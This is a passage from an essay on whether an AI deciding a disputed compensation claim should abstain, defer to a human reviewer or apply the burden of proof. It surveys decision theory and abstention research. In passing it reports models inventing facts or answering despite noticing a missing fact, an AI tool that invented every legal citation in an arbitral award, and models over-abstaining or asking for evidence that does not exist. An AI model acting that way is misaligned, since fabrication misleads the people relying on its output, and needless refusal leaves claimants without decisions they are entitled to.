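The AI should therefore report that it suspends judgment about the cause of the disease. Whether it should also decline to decide the claim depends on how much harm would result from leaving the claim undecided.

### Chow's rule

The standard calculation for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read printed characters. When type is worn or smudged, a machine can guess the letter or reject it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem of minimising expected loss, with a loss assigned to each consequence of the machine's decisions. He returned to the subject in 1970, and engineers now call the result Chow's rule. A machine following the rule abstains when the loss from abstaining is less than the expected loss of the better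 decision.

To the earlier costs, A for a wrong grant and B for a wrong refusal, the rule adds C, the cost of abstaining, such as the delay and the price of a further review. Abstaining is cheapest when C is below both the expected cost of granting, (1 − p) × A, and that of refusing, p × B, which means

C / B < p < 1 − C / A.

If each error carries a loss of 100 and abstaining carries a loss of 15, the AI should abstain whenever the probability that granting is correct lies between 0.15 and 0.85. At 0.5, either decision has an expected loss of 50, so abstaining reduces the expected loss by 35. At 0.9, granting has an expected loss of 10, which is less than the loss from abstaining, so the AI should grant.

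| Cost of wrongly granting | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of abstaining | Abstain between | Best course at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 and 0.85 | abstain |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | abstain |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | never | grant or refuse |
| 100 | 300 | 15 | 0.05 and 0.85 | abstain |
| 100 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 and 0.40 | grant |

The fourth row changes an earlier result. If a wrong refusal carries a loss of 300, an AI that had to decide would grant a claim at a probability of 0.5, with an expected loss of 50. Abstaining is better, with a loss of only 15. When the loss from abstaining is this small, the AI does better to abstain in many cases that are not exact ties, so an AI that followed the rule might leave a large share of its cases undecided.

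The AI doesn't need to know the exact probability to apply the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) shows that two yes-or-no questions are enough. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 15 for abstaining, the AI asks whether the claim meets a strict standard of 0.85 and whether it meets a lenient standard of 0.15. It grants a claim that meets both, refuses a claim that meets neither, and abstains on a claim that meets only the lenient one. This helps because large neural networks often estimate exact probabilities poorly.

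The answers to those questions still have to be right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to each claim in a group of which only 70 per cent are sound, it will grant them all at an average cost of 30 per claim, when abstaining would have cost 15.

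### Coverage and error

A system that abstains on its hardest cases makes fewer mistakes but decides fewer cases. Suppose a well-calibrated AI has 1,000 claims to decide. Its confidence in the better answer is 0.95 for 400 of them, 0.80 for 300, 0.65 for 200 and 0.50 for the remaining 100. The table again assigns a penalty of 100 to an error and 15 to an abstention.

| Claims the AI decides | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate on decided claims | Total cost |
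|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 200 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Confidence of at least 0.65 | 90% | 150 | 17% | 16,500 |
| Confidence of at least 0.80 | 70% | 80 | 11% | 12,500 |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 40% | 20 | 5% | 11,000 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 15,000 |

Abstaining on the 100 tied claims prevents 50 errors. Abstaining on more claims prevents fewer errors per hundred: 35 for the claims at 0.65, 20 at 0.80, and 5 at 0.95. Abstaining is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than 15 errors per hundred claims, because one error is as bad as 6.7 abstentions. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) states the general result, which goes back to Chow, that the slope at any point on a graph of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold.

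An error rate therefore means little without the coverage. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 5 per cent error rate for this AI without mentioning that it leaves 600 of every 1,000 claims for someone else to decide.

### Doubt from conflict and doubt from ignorance

Chow's rule uses only the probability, so it treats a tie between strong reports the same as a case with almost no evidence, even though more evidence is much more likely to help in the second case.

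*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In an ambiguity rejection, the system abstains because it can't reliably tell which answer is right, for example because similar cases have opposite answers. In a novelty rejection, it abstains because the case is too unlike its training data. A worker exposed to an ordinary mix of dust and cigarette smoke might be an ambiguous case, while a worker exposed to a newly invented industrial powder would be a novel one.

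The checks for novelty and ambiguity usually need different designs. A filter can detect novelty by comparing each new file with past files, without using the system's prediction, but detecting ambiguity usually requires looking at that prediction. Even with both checks, the fund would not know whether the evidence was evenly balanced. Hendrickx and colleagues note that cases may look alike because the data omit a relevant fact, so the system can also reject a case as ambiguous when evidence is missing.

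In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be determined"), and it chose correctly on 82.6 per cent of 44,597 test items. But TBD covers incomplete, conflicting and insufficient evidence, so the answer alone does not show whether the evidence conflicts or is lacking. Separate labels help only if systems use them correctly, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in one fact-checking contest scored above 0.1 on the "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" labels.

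### How scoring discourages abstention

Language models often guess because their tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model scores highest on such a test, on average, by never abstaining. Siding at random with one of the worker's two physicians earns half a point on average, while saying that the evidence is balanced earns nothing.

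Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

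This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 / (1 − t) points, so the loss from abstaining is 1 − t times the loss from a mistake. If the fund sets the losses at 15 for abstaining and 100 for a mistake, the ratio is 0.15, so the matching target t is 0.85 and the penalty for a mistake is about 5.7 points.

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it causes, but they think this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on how the answers are used. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally large. A compensation fund knows how it will use the answers, so it could do better by setting separate penalties for wrongly granting a claim and wrongly refusing one.

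### Training models to hesitate

Simply telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer seems to have little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models could abstain, and were told they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, while their error rates stayed above 10 per cent.

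The researchers then used the penalty in training, a method they call reinforced hesitation. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ). They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, its errors fell below 2 per cent, and it abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

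A second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems. The last two columns of the table show its results per 100 questions with two different penalties applied.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
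| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The most cautious model performs best when errors are penalized heavily and worst when they are penalized lightly. Whoever chooses the training penalty therefore decides how many people will go without an answer. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt, but its behavior changed only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a newer training method that does teach models to adapt to a stated target.

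The puzzles and mathematics problems all had correct answers that a better model could find. The researchers suggest asking the same model again after it abstains, and on the logic puzzles this raised one model's accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. If the evidence on a claim is evenly balanced, though, repeated asking would probably just continue until the model happened to pick a side.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

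A model could abstain because it is unsure, or because a question resembles ones that people usually decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-phase experiment designed to find out which. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the models' confidence. In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

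OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. Under Chow's rule, that would be the right threshold if abstaining were 23 per cent as bad as a mistake. The researchers had not told the model how bad either outcome was, but they did warn it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

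In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B to resemble its state on high-confidence or low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent under the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 per cent under the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that an internal signal of confidence helps control whether a model answers.

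GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently when deciding whether to answer. Its accuracy was 69.1 per cent on the questions it chose to answer and 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Per 100 questions, it avoided about 23 errors but gave up about 34 correct answers. If its other answers stayed the same, this is worthwhile only when abstaining is less than about 40 per cent as bad as making a mistake. Its recorded confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a strict confidence cut-off should have left far fewer errors among the same number of answers.

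In the final phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence level. The prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5 per cent of the time at most levels, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest level. Small changes of wording also had large effects in other experiments. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier statement by the assistant cut Gemma's abstention by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 points in another model, gpt-oss, perhaps because the user was asking it to confirm something it could not. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, suggests that yes-or-no questions discourage abstention because a guess seems to carry little penalty,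 and a compensation claim is a question of this kind.

An AI's decision to abstain is therefore some evidence that it is unsure, but how unsure it must be before it abstains may depend on the wording of the prompt. The fund would have to test the exact wording it planned to use.

### Results on AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, evaluated 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, many of which a model should decline to answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared reasoning models from six families with versions that lacked that training.

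Reasoning models often notice that a question is missing a necessary fact but answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a phone call that omits the initial rate. A model may write that the rate is missing, then invent one and give an exact price. Qwen3-4B did something like this in more than 40% of the cases where it had identified a missing fact.

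Li and Gu trained the model to imitate its own behaviour when a prompt reminded it that it could abstain. They used only the phone-call question and ten training steps. The share of 744 test questions that the model handled correctly rose from 66.9 to 86.6 per cent, and on those from AbstentionBench it rose from 63.0 to 83.3 per cent. The trained model wrongly abstained on only 3.2 per cent of the answerable questions, up from none. The reminder without training had already raised the overall share to 81.9 per cent, so much of the original failure came from the model not abstaining even though it could detect the gap.

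These gains may not carry over to the worker's claim. The unanswerable questions in Li and Gu's test are missing a fact, whereas the worker's file has plenty of facts that point in opposite directions. *TIAR* (2026) lists six situations that AbstentionBench covers: unknown answers, unclear intent, outdated information, insufficient context, false premises and subjective questions. None involves a conflict between equally credible experts.

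Experiments closer to that situation are less encouraging. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models instructions for a robot and pictures of its surroundings. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6 per cent when it was unclear which object the instruction referred to. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different sources and let them reply that the question could not be answered. Most models still answered most of the time, although they had too little information to resolve the conflict. An AI may therefore be least likely to abstain in the cases where the philosophical argument for abstaining is strongest.

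### Searching before abstaining

An AI can combine abstention with the earlier advice to keep weighing the evidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system in which a language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. The judge gives a verdict if it is confident. Otherwise, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure.

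The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the system sets the two confidence thresholds using cases with known answers. In tests with four judges, two answering models and four sets of questions, the average error rate among the verdicts stayed at or below the chosen level. Searching also let the judges decide many more cases. With a limit of 20 per cent, one judge went from deciding 7 per cent of the cases in one set to 82 per cent. With a stricter limit of 5 per cent, however, no judge decided more than about 2 per cent of the cases in the hardest set.

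Searching made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 per cent of cases. That could easily happen with the worker's claim, where a search might turn up good studies on both dust and smoking. The system sensibly abstains when the new evidence leaves the judge too unsure.

To copy the design, the fund would need a large set of past claims whose true cause it knew, but disputed claims are the least likely to have a known answer. The promised error rate, like calibration, is also only an average over many cases. Badshah and colleagues describe the abstentions as cases for human review, but their experiment did not include a review. That is reasonable for a test of accuracy, but a worker waiting for money needs somebody to carry out the review.

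### Does abstaining favour one side?

The main objection to abstention is that it leaves things as they are, which usually favors one party. If the AI reports that the evidence is balanced and nothing else happens, the fund keeps its 100 units. Suppose instead that the worker already receives payments and the fund asks the AI whether to stop them. The medical evidence is the same and the AI abstains again, but the worker keeps the money. In both cases the money stays with whoever had it at the start, even if nobody chose that as the rule.

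The objection also undermines the calculation in favour of abstaining. Chow's rule assumed a fixed loss of 15 for abstaining. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that this is a special case, in which whoever decides next always has the same expected loss. If nobody decides next, abstaining on a new claim has the same effect as refusing it, so the expected loss at 0.5 is 50, plus any loss from delay or paperwork. Abstaining is then never better than refusing, and it is no longer the best choice between 0.15 and 0.85.

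Defenders of abstention can reply that the fund need not treat an undecided claim like a refused one. A refusal puts a finding against the worker on record, and he may have to appeal within a time limit. An undecided claim can stay open until a biopsy or an old dust measurement turns up, and the fund can make temporary payments in the meantime. The worker also gets a more accurate report, that the evidence was balanced rather than that his illness had another cause.

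The AI can also abstain on part of a claim. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out tasks, counts blocking the problematic step while completing the safe ones as a valid abstention. The AI could likewise find that the worker has the disease and that he inhaled dust for twenty years, and abstain only on what caused the disease. Whoever takes up the claim would then have to decide only that question.

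These replies work when abstention is a step towards a decision, or when the AI only has to report, as in a medical summary, and doesn't have to choose between the two sides. But abstention still isn't neutral while a claim is undecided, because temporary payments favour the worker and withholding them favours the fund. So before the AI starts abstaining on claims, the fund has to settle who will decide them, by what date, and whether the worker gets any money while he waits.

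## The view that the AI should defer to someone else

If the AI defers, the worker still gets a decision, because a reviewer has to make one. People who favour deferral think the reviewer may have information, skill or authority that the AI lacks.

Nobody recorded how dusty the worker's job was, but a human reviewer could phone the worker's old foreman and ask. A chest radiologist who looks for dust disease every week might notice something in the scan that the AI and both physicians missed. In either case, the AI would defer because the reviewer is more likely to be right.

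Legal authority is another kind of reason to defer, because a correct decision may have no legal force if the wrong person makes it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a Quebec Superior Court case about arbitration, in which the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had left the core of the decision to an AI tool, which had invented every legal citation in it. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI for help. If the law gives the power to decide compensation claims to an officer of the fund, that officer has to decide the worker's claim, even if the AI has the better record.

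### Chang's argument about hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, thinks machines should hand some choices to people no matter who is more accurate. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her examples include whether to become a physician or an architect, and whether to live in the country or the city.

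Philosophers usually test whether two options are exactly equal by improving one slightly. Suppose someone has no preference between two jobs. If the jobs were exactly equal, a small bonus would make one better. If the person still has no preference after hearing about the bonus, the jobs were not equal. Wang uses this test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) and calls such options incommensurable, a broader category than Chang's.

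Chang believes that people can settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one of the options. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she explains that someone who commits to being a philosopher gains a new reason to be one. A machine cannot make that commitment for anybody, though it might predict what a person would commit to. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports from a 2025 talk that Chang thinks machine and human values will diverge unless the person actually makes the commitment.

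Chang's argument for deferring to people doesn't depend on whether they are more accurate than the AI. She would still send hard choices to them if the AI could predict every one of their commitments. By contrast, someone who defers to a radiologist because she reads scans better should stop once the AI reads them better.

Her view of what AI may do has changed somewhat. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), she wrote that if designers could not get AI to respect human values, it should not make any of our decisions. In *Human in the Loop!* she accepts that machines already make decisions for people and will make more. She therefore wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, she writes that a machine facing a hard choice "should halt its processing and await human input".

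The worker's claim is mostly not a hard choice in Chang's sense. His physicians disagree about what caused his disease, and a reviewer can't make dust the cause by committing to that answer. Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty. She holds that something about the options always rules out flipping a coin in a hard choice, but that nothing about the options themselves does so under uncertainty. Her argument therefore gives the AI no reason to send the claim to a person merely because the evidence is evenly balanced.

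Chang's argument applies much better to how the fund should weigh a wrong refusal against a wrong payment. That is a question about values, and two reasonable answers may be on a par. Chang thinks people should choose between those answers, but they could choose once and let the AI apply that choice to a thousand claims, so her argument does not require a human to review each tie.

An AI would need a way to tell a conflict of values from a tie in the evidence. Wang argues that a system built to maximise a single score cannot identify a hard choice, because the score always ranks one option higher or makes the two equal. A 50/50 split in the system's probabilities does not identify a hard choice either, since uncertainty and equality can both produce that split. Wang suggests using several scoring models that give the objectives slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when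 the models rank the options differently.

For the fund, the models might all set the cost of a wrong grant at 100 but set the cost of a wrong refusal anywhere from 80 to 125. The threshold for granting then ranges from 0.56 down to 0.44, so the models give different answers for a claim at a probability of 0.5, even if a new document raises it to 0.52. If all the models had set both costs at 100, the same document would have been enough to grant the claim. Wang proposes this idea but has not tested it.

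Wang also criticises Chang's proposal, arguing that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. Wang adds that people have used ordinary software for decades without expecting it to recognise hard choices, but concedes that failing to recognise them matters more in AI systems, which do a wider range of work with less supervision. The first objection has little force for a compensation fund, which can usually wait a few days for an answer. The second has more force, because the fund could reasonably be content with a system that never recognises a hard choice if people had already settled the values it applies.

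### Learning to defer

When a reviewer is supposed to improve accuracy, the AI can compare the reviewer's likely mistakes with its own. Chow's rule used one fixed cost for every abstention. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, replaces that cost with an estimate of what will happen next:

expected loss from deferring = expected loss from the reviewer's decision + cost of asking.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, studies how a system can learn to make this comparison.

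If either error on a tied claim would cause a loss of 100, the AI's expected loss from deciding the claim itself is 50. Asking a reviewer adds a loss of 5. If the reviewer is right on 60 per cent of such claims, deferring has an expected loss of 40 + 5 = 45, so it is the better choice. If the reviewer is right on only 52 per cent, deferring has an expected loss of 48 + 5 = 53, and the AI should decide the claim itself. Deferring has the lower expected loss only when the reviewer is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

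The new formula can greatly change how many claims the AI defers. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, an AI with a fixed penalty of 15 for abstaining left 600 undecided. If it can instead defer to a reviewer who is right 60 per cent of the time on every kind of claim, it should defer only the 100 tied claims, because it is right at least 65 per cent of the time on the others.

Deferral is not always the cautious choice either. If a wrong refusal costs 300 and a wrong grant still costs 100, the AI can grant a tied claim at an expected loss of 50. A reviewer who simply follows his own opinion, and is right 60 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct, has an expected loss of 80, and asking him costs another 5. He would have to be right more than 77.5 per cent of the time to justify deferral. A less accurate reviewer who takes the costs into account would grant the claim whatever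 he thought of the evidence, so asking him would add 5 to the loss without changing the decision.

To learn when to defer, a system needs the file, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer from past claims. In the two-stage method, engineers first train a model to predict the correct answer. They then train a second model to choose between that prediction and the reviewer, with a penalty for each error and each request for help. For a new claim, the second model uses only the file to choose the option with the lower expected penalty. In the single-stage method, engineers train both parts together, so the predictor can specialize in claims that the reviewer handles badly.

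The loss itself is hard to minimise in training because a decision flips abruptly from right to wrong, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute. Mao spends much of the thesis proving that, for certain substitutes, a system that gets close to the lowest possible substitute loss also gets close to the lowest possible real loss.

Those proofs depend on knowing the correct answers. If the fund trained the system on the reviewer's past decisions instead, the reviewer would never count as wrong, so deferring would never cost more than 5. The system would then learn to defer every claim it is less than 95 per cent sure about.

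### Choosing among several experts

The same comparison applies when the AI can choose among several reviewers. In Mao's framework, experts can be people or more capable models, and the cost of using one can vary with the case. The table gives invented figures for a tied claim where either error costs 100.

| Who decides | Chance of being right on this claim | Cost of asking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
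| The AI | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| A larger AI model | 55% | 1 | 46 |
| The fund's general reviewer | 60% | 5 | 45 |
| A chest radiologist | 75% | 15 | 40 |
| A panel of three specialists | 80% | 35 | 55 |

The radiologist is the best choice here. The panel is more accurate, but not by enough to cover its cost. If human review also caused a delay that cost the worker 10, the radiologist's total would rise to 50 and the larger model, at 46, would become the best choice.

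The accuracy figures must come from claims like the one in dispute. A radiologist may be excellent at interpreting a mark on the scan but no better than anyone else at estimating how much dust the worker inhaled in 1985. This is another reason to break the physicians' disagreement into separate issues before deferring, so that the AI can refer each one to someone who knows about it.

### Asking for evidence or passing on the case

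An AI that lacks a document can request it without handing the case to someone else. If a dust measurement exists and would probably settle the worker's claim, deferring means the reviewer has to request it instead. If the file is already complete, asking for more evidence only causes delay.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. They showed models 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases, which made 200 evidence states. A model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. If it asked, it received one item and then had to diagnose or defer. The researchers did not reveal how much evidence they were holding back.

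| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. They disagreed in 37 of the 50 states with complete evidence, where Qwen asked for more information half the time although there was none left. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since the researchers turned off GPT's step-by-step reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults. Even so, the choice of model could determine whether a patient gets an answer, a question or a referral.

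Asking for information may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but it did not clearly make its diagnoses more accurate. The researchers compared the items Qwen requested with items drawn at random from the same case. After a requested item, Qwen made a diagnosis 68 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of those diagnoses were correct. After a random item, it made one 57 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent were correct.

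Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain. When it could also ask or defer, its wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, while its correct ones fell from 105 to 78. In the 50 states with complete evidence, wrong diagnoses fell further, from 9 to 2, but many of the other cases ended in requests that nobody could fulfil.

Whether the extra options are worthwhile depends on how accurate the clinicians are. Qwen left 63 states undiagnosed with two options and 92 with three. If clinicians took over all of these states and were equally accurate on both sets, they would have to be right more than about 93 per cent of the time for the three-option version to produce more correct diagnoses. No clinician took part in the experiment, and the data did not include the best action for each state.

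The experiment tests how models handle incomplete evidence, not evenly balanced evidence. Each synthetic patient had one recorded diagnosis, and the researchers created doubt by hiding facts. Even the complete files did not contain two sound expert reports with opposite conclusions. The models differed in how readily they handed over a case, but the experiment can't show which model would recognise that the evidence on the worker's claim is evenly balanced.

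### Are reviewers better on the cases that split experts?

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well he will do on deferred claims, because those claims are harder than average. Suppose half of all scans are clear and half are faint, and specialists read 95 per cent of the clear ones correctly but only 55 per cent of the faint ones. They are then right 75 per cent of the time overall, but only 55 per cent of the time if the AI defers just the faint scans.

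Two specialists who read independently will disagree on about 10 per cent of the clear scans and 50 per cent of the faint ones. Most of the scans they disagree on are therefore faint, and a third specialist who reads only those scans will be right about 61 per cent of the time. If asking adds 5 to the loss, the expected loss from deferring is 44, rather than the 30 you would expect from the overall accuracy. Deferring is still slightly better than not deferring in this example.

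Real readers may do better or worse than this. The specialists who read chest X-rays of Zimbabwean gold miners barely agreed on films that showed the mildest disease, so one more reader might add little on such a film. A reviewer who can examine the worker or question witnesses has a better chance of helping, because he can get evidence that isn't on the film.

The best-known medical test of deferral is more encouraging. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a system that learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. On British breast-screening records, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two people read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did not miss more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent.

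CoDoC's results show that an AI and clinicians can make different mistakes, so choosing between them case by case can work better than relying on either alone. But the study used readings clinicians had already made in their ordinary work, so it did not show how they would perform if the AI took the easy scans and sent them hard ones all day. It also covered every kind of scan, and a system can do well over a whole screening programme without helping much on the few scans that divide experts.

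### Workload and delay

Every deferred claim also takes up a reviewer's time. If the fund's reviewer spends two hours on each claim and has 30 hours a week, he can decide 15 claims a week. The 100 tied claims would take him nearly seven weeks.

The delay can cancel out what the fund gains by deferring. A reviewer who is right 60 per cent of the time saves 5 on each tied claim. If each week of waiting costs a worker 2, the delay cancels out that saving after two and a half weeks, when the reviewer has decided about 37 claims. The other 63 workers would have done better if the AI had decided at once. The fund could hire a second reviewer or make temporary payments while people wait, but it has to count those costs too.

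Yang and Wu mention in one sentence that inappropriate deferrals could delay care or add to clinicians' workload, but they did not measure either effect. This omission matters when comparing models because GPT-5.6 Terra deferred 17 times as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same cases. A clinic that switched from Gemini 3.7 Flash to GPT-5.6 Terra could find its queue much longer with no change in its patients.

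### Reliance on the AI's account of the case

A reviewer adds little if he mainly repeats what the AI wrote. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. Showing readers passages from the sources was safer. When the AI finds a tie, it has no answer to pass on, but its summary could still favour one physician by presenting her report first or explaining it more fully.

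If the reviewer only follows that accidental slant, he decides tied claims correctly half the time. The expected loss is then 50 from his decision plus 5 for asking him. The fund pays more for the same accuracy, and the worker wrongly believes that somebody has checked his claim.

The fund could reduce this risk by giving the reviewer both physicians' reports and asking for a provisional decision before he sees the AI's analysis. This takes longer, but the fund would learn how often the analysis changes his mind. It could also mix in old claims with known answers and deliberately faulty AI summaries, and count how many faults he catches.

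### Uneven effects across groups

Deferral can improve average accuracy while leaving some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this for abstention in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Across five image and text datasets, letting models abstain when unsure often widened accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell on the cases the models still classified.

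Deferring unsure cases can lower an AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps if it is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose the AI has seen few files from small quarries. Out of 100 claims from workers at these quarries, it is confident about 40 but right about only 16 of them, and it is unsure about 60 but right about 36. Its accuracy on all the claims is 52 per cent. If it defers the 60 unsure ones, its accuracy on those it keeps falls to 40 per cent. The workers who most need a reviewer don't get one, because the AI defers only the claims it is unsure about.

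Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all the groups. They did not test what happens after a model abstains, when a human reviewer could narrow or widen the remaining gaps. The fund would have to compare groups on the final decisions and on waiting times, since a group whose claims the AI often abstains on will wait longer.

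### The AI arbitrator and its human reviewer

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, already runs a system in which a person reviews an AI's work on real disputes. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) reports that the AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. Both sides have to agree to use it.

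The parties submit their documents and check the AI's summaries of their claims. A human arbitrator trained to use the tool then considers the summaries and the parties' comments. The arbitrator directs the AI to produce a legal analysis and a draft award, and revises the draft. The law firm Dechert, which described these steps in April 2026, notes that the human issues the award and is responsible for it. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

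The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator only recommends an award, and a human arbitrator takes part in every decision, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The human therefore has the authority to decide, and because the AI does not choose which cases to defer, it cannot confidently keep one it should have passed on. However, a person has to review the easy cases as well as the hard ones, so any savings must come from faster preparation and drafting. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Those figures do not show whether the awards are as good as before.

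The design protects the parties better against misread facts than against poorly weighed evidence. A builder can spot that the AI has misread his invoice, because he knows what the invoice says. It is harder for anyone to notice that the AI has given too little weight to one of two sound expert reports in a well-written draft, and the human arbitrator sees the AI's summary before deciding. The Quebec case, which did not involve this system, shows how badly review can fail when the person responsible relies on an AI's reasoning without checking it.

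Construction disputes often depend on conflicting expert evidence, for example about whether bad design or bad workmanship cracked a wall. The association's process ensures that a person is responsible for the award, but that person may study both reports and find them as evenly balanced as the AI did. An arbitrator still has to issue an award, and lawyers would usually expect the burden of proof to determine who loses.

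## The view that the burden of proof should settle it

When two expert reports are equally good and a judge has tried and failed to resolve their disagreement, the standard rule is that the party with the burden of persuasion loses. Supporters of this view want an AI to apply the same rule. The worker would then get a decision without anyone having to pretend to know what caused his disease.

### Why courts need a rule for ties

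Winter (1971) argues in *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* that courts exist to settle disputes as well as to find the truth. If judges waited for certainty, cases would never end, and the costs could grow until even the winner was worse off. Litigation therefore has "no ties or sudden death overtimes". Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that judges have a legal duty to give judgment and cannot answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear").

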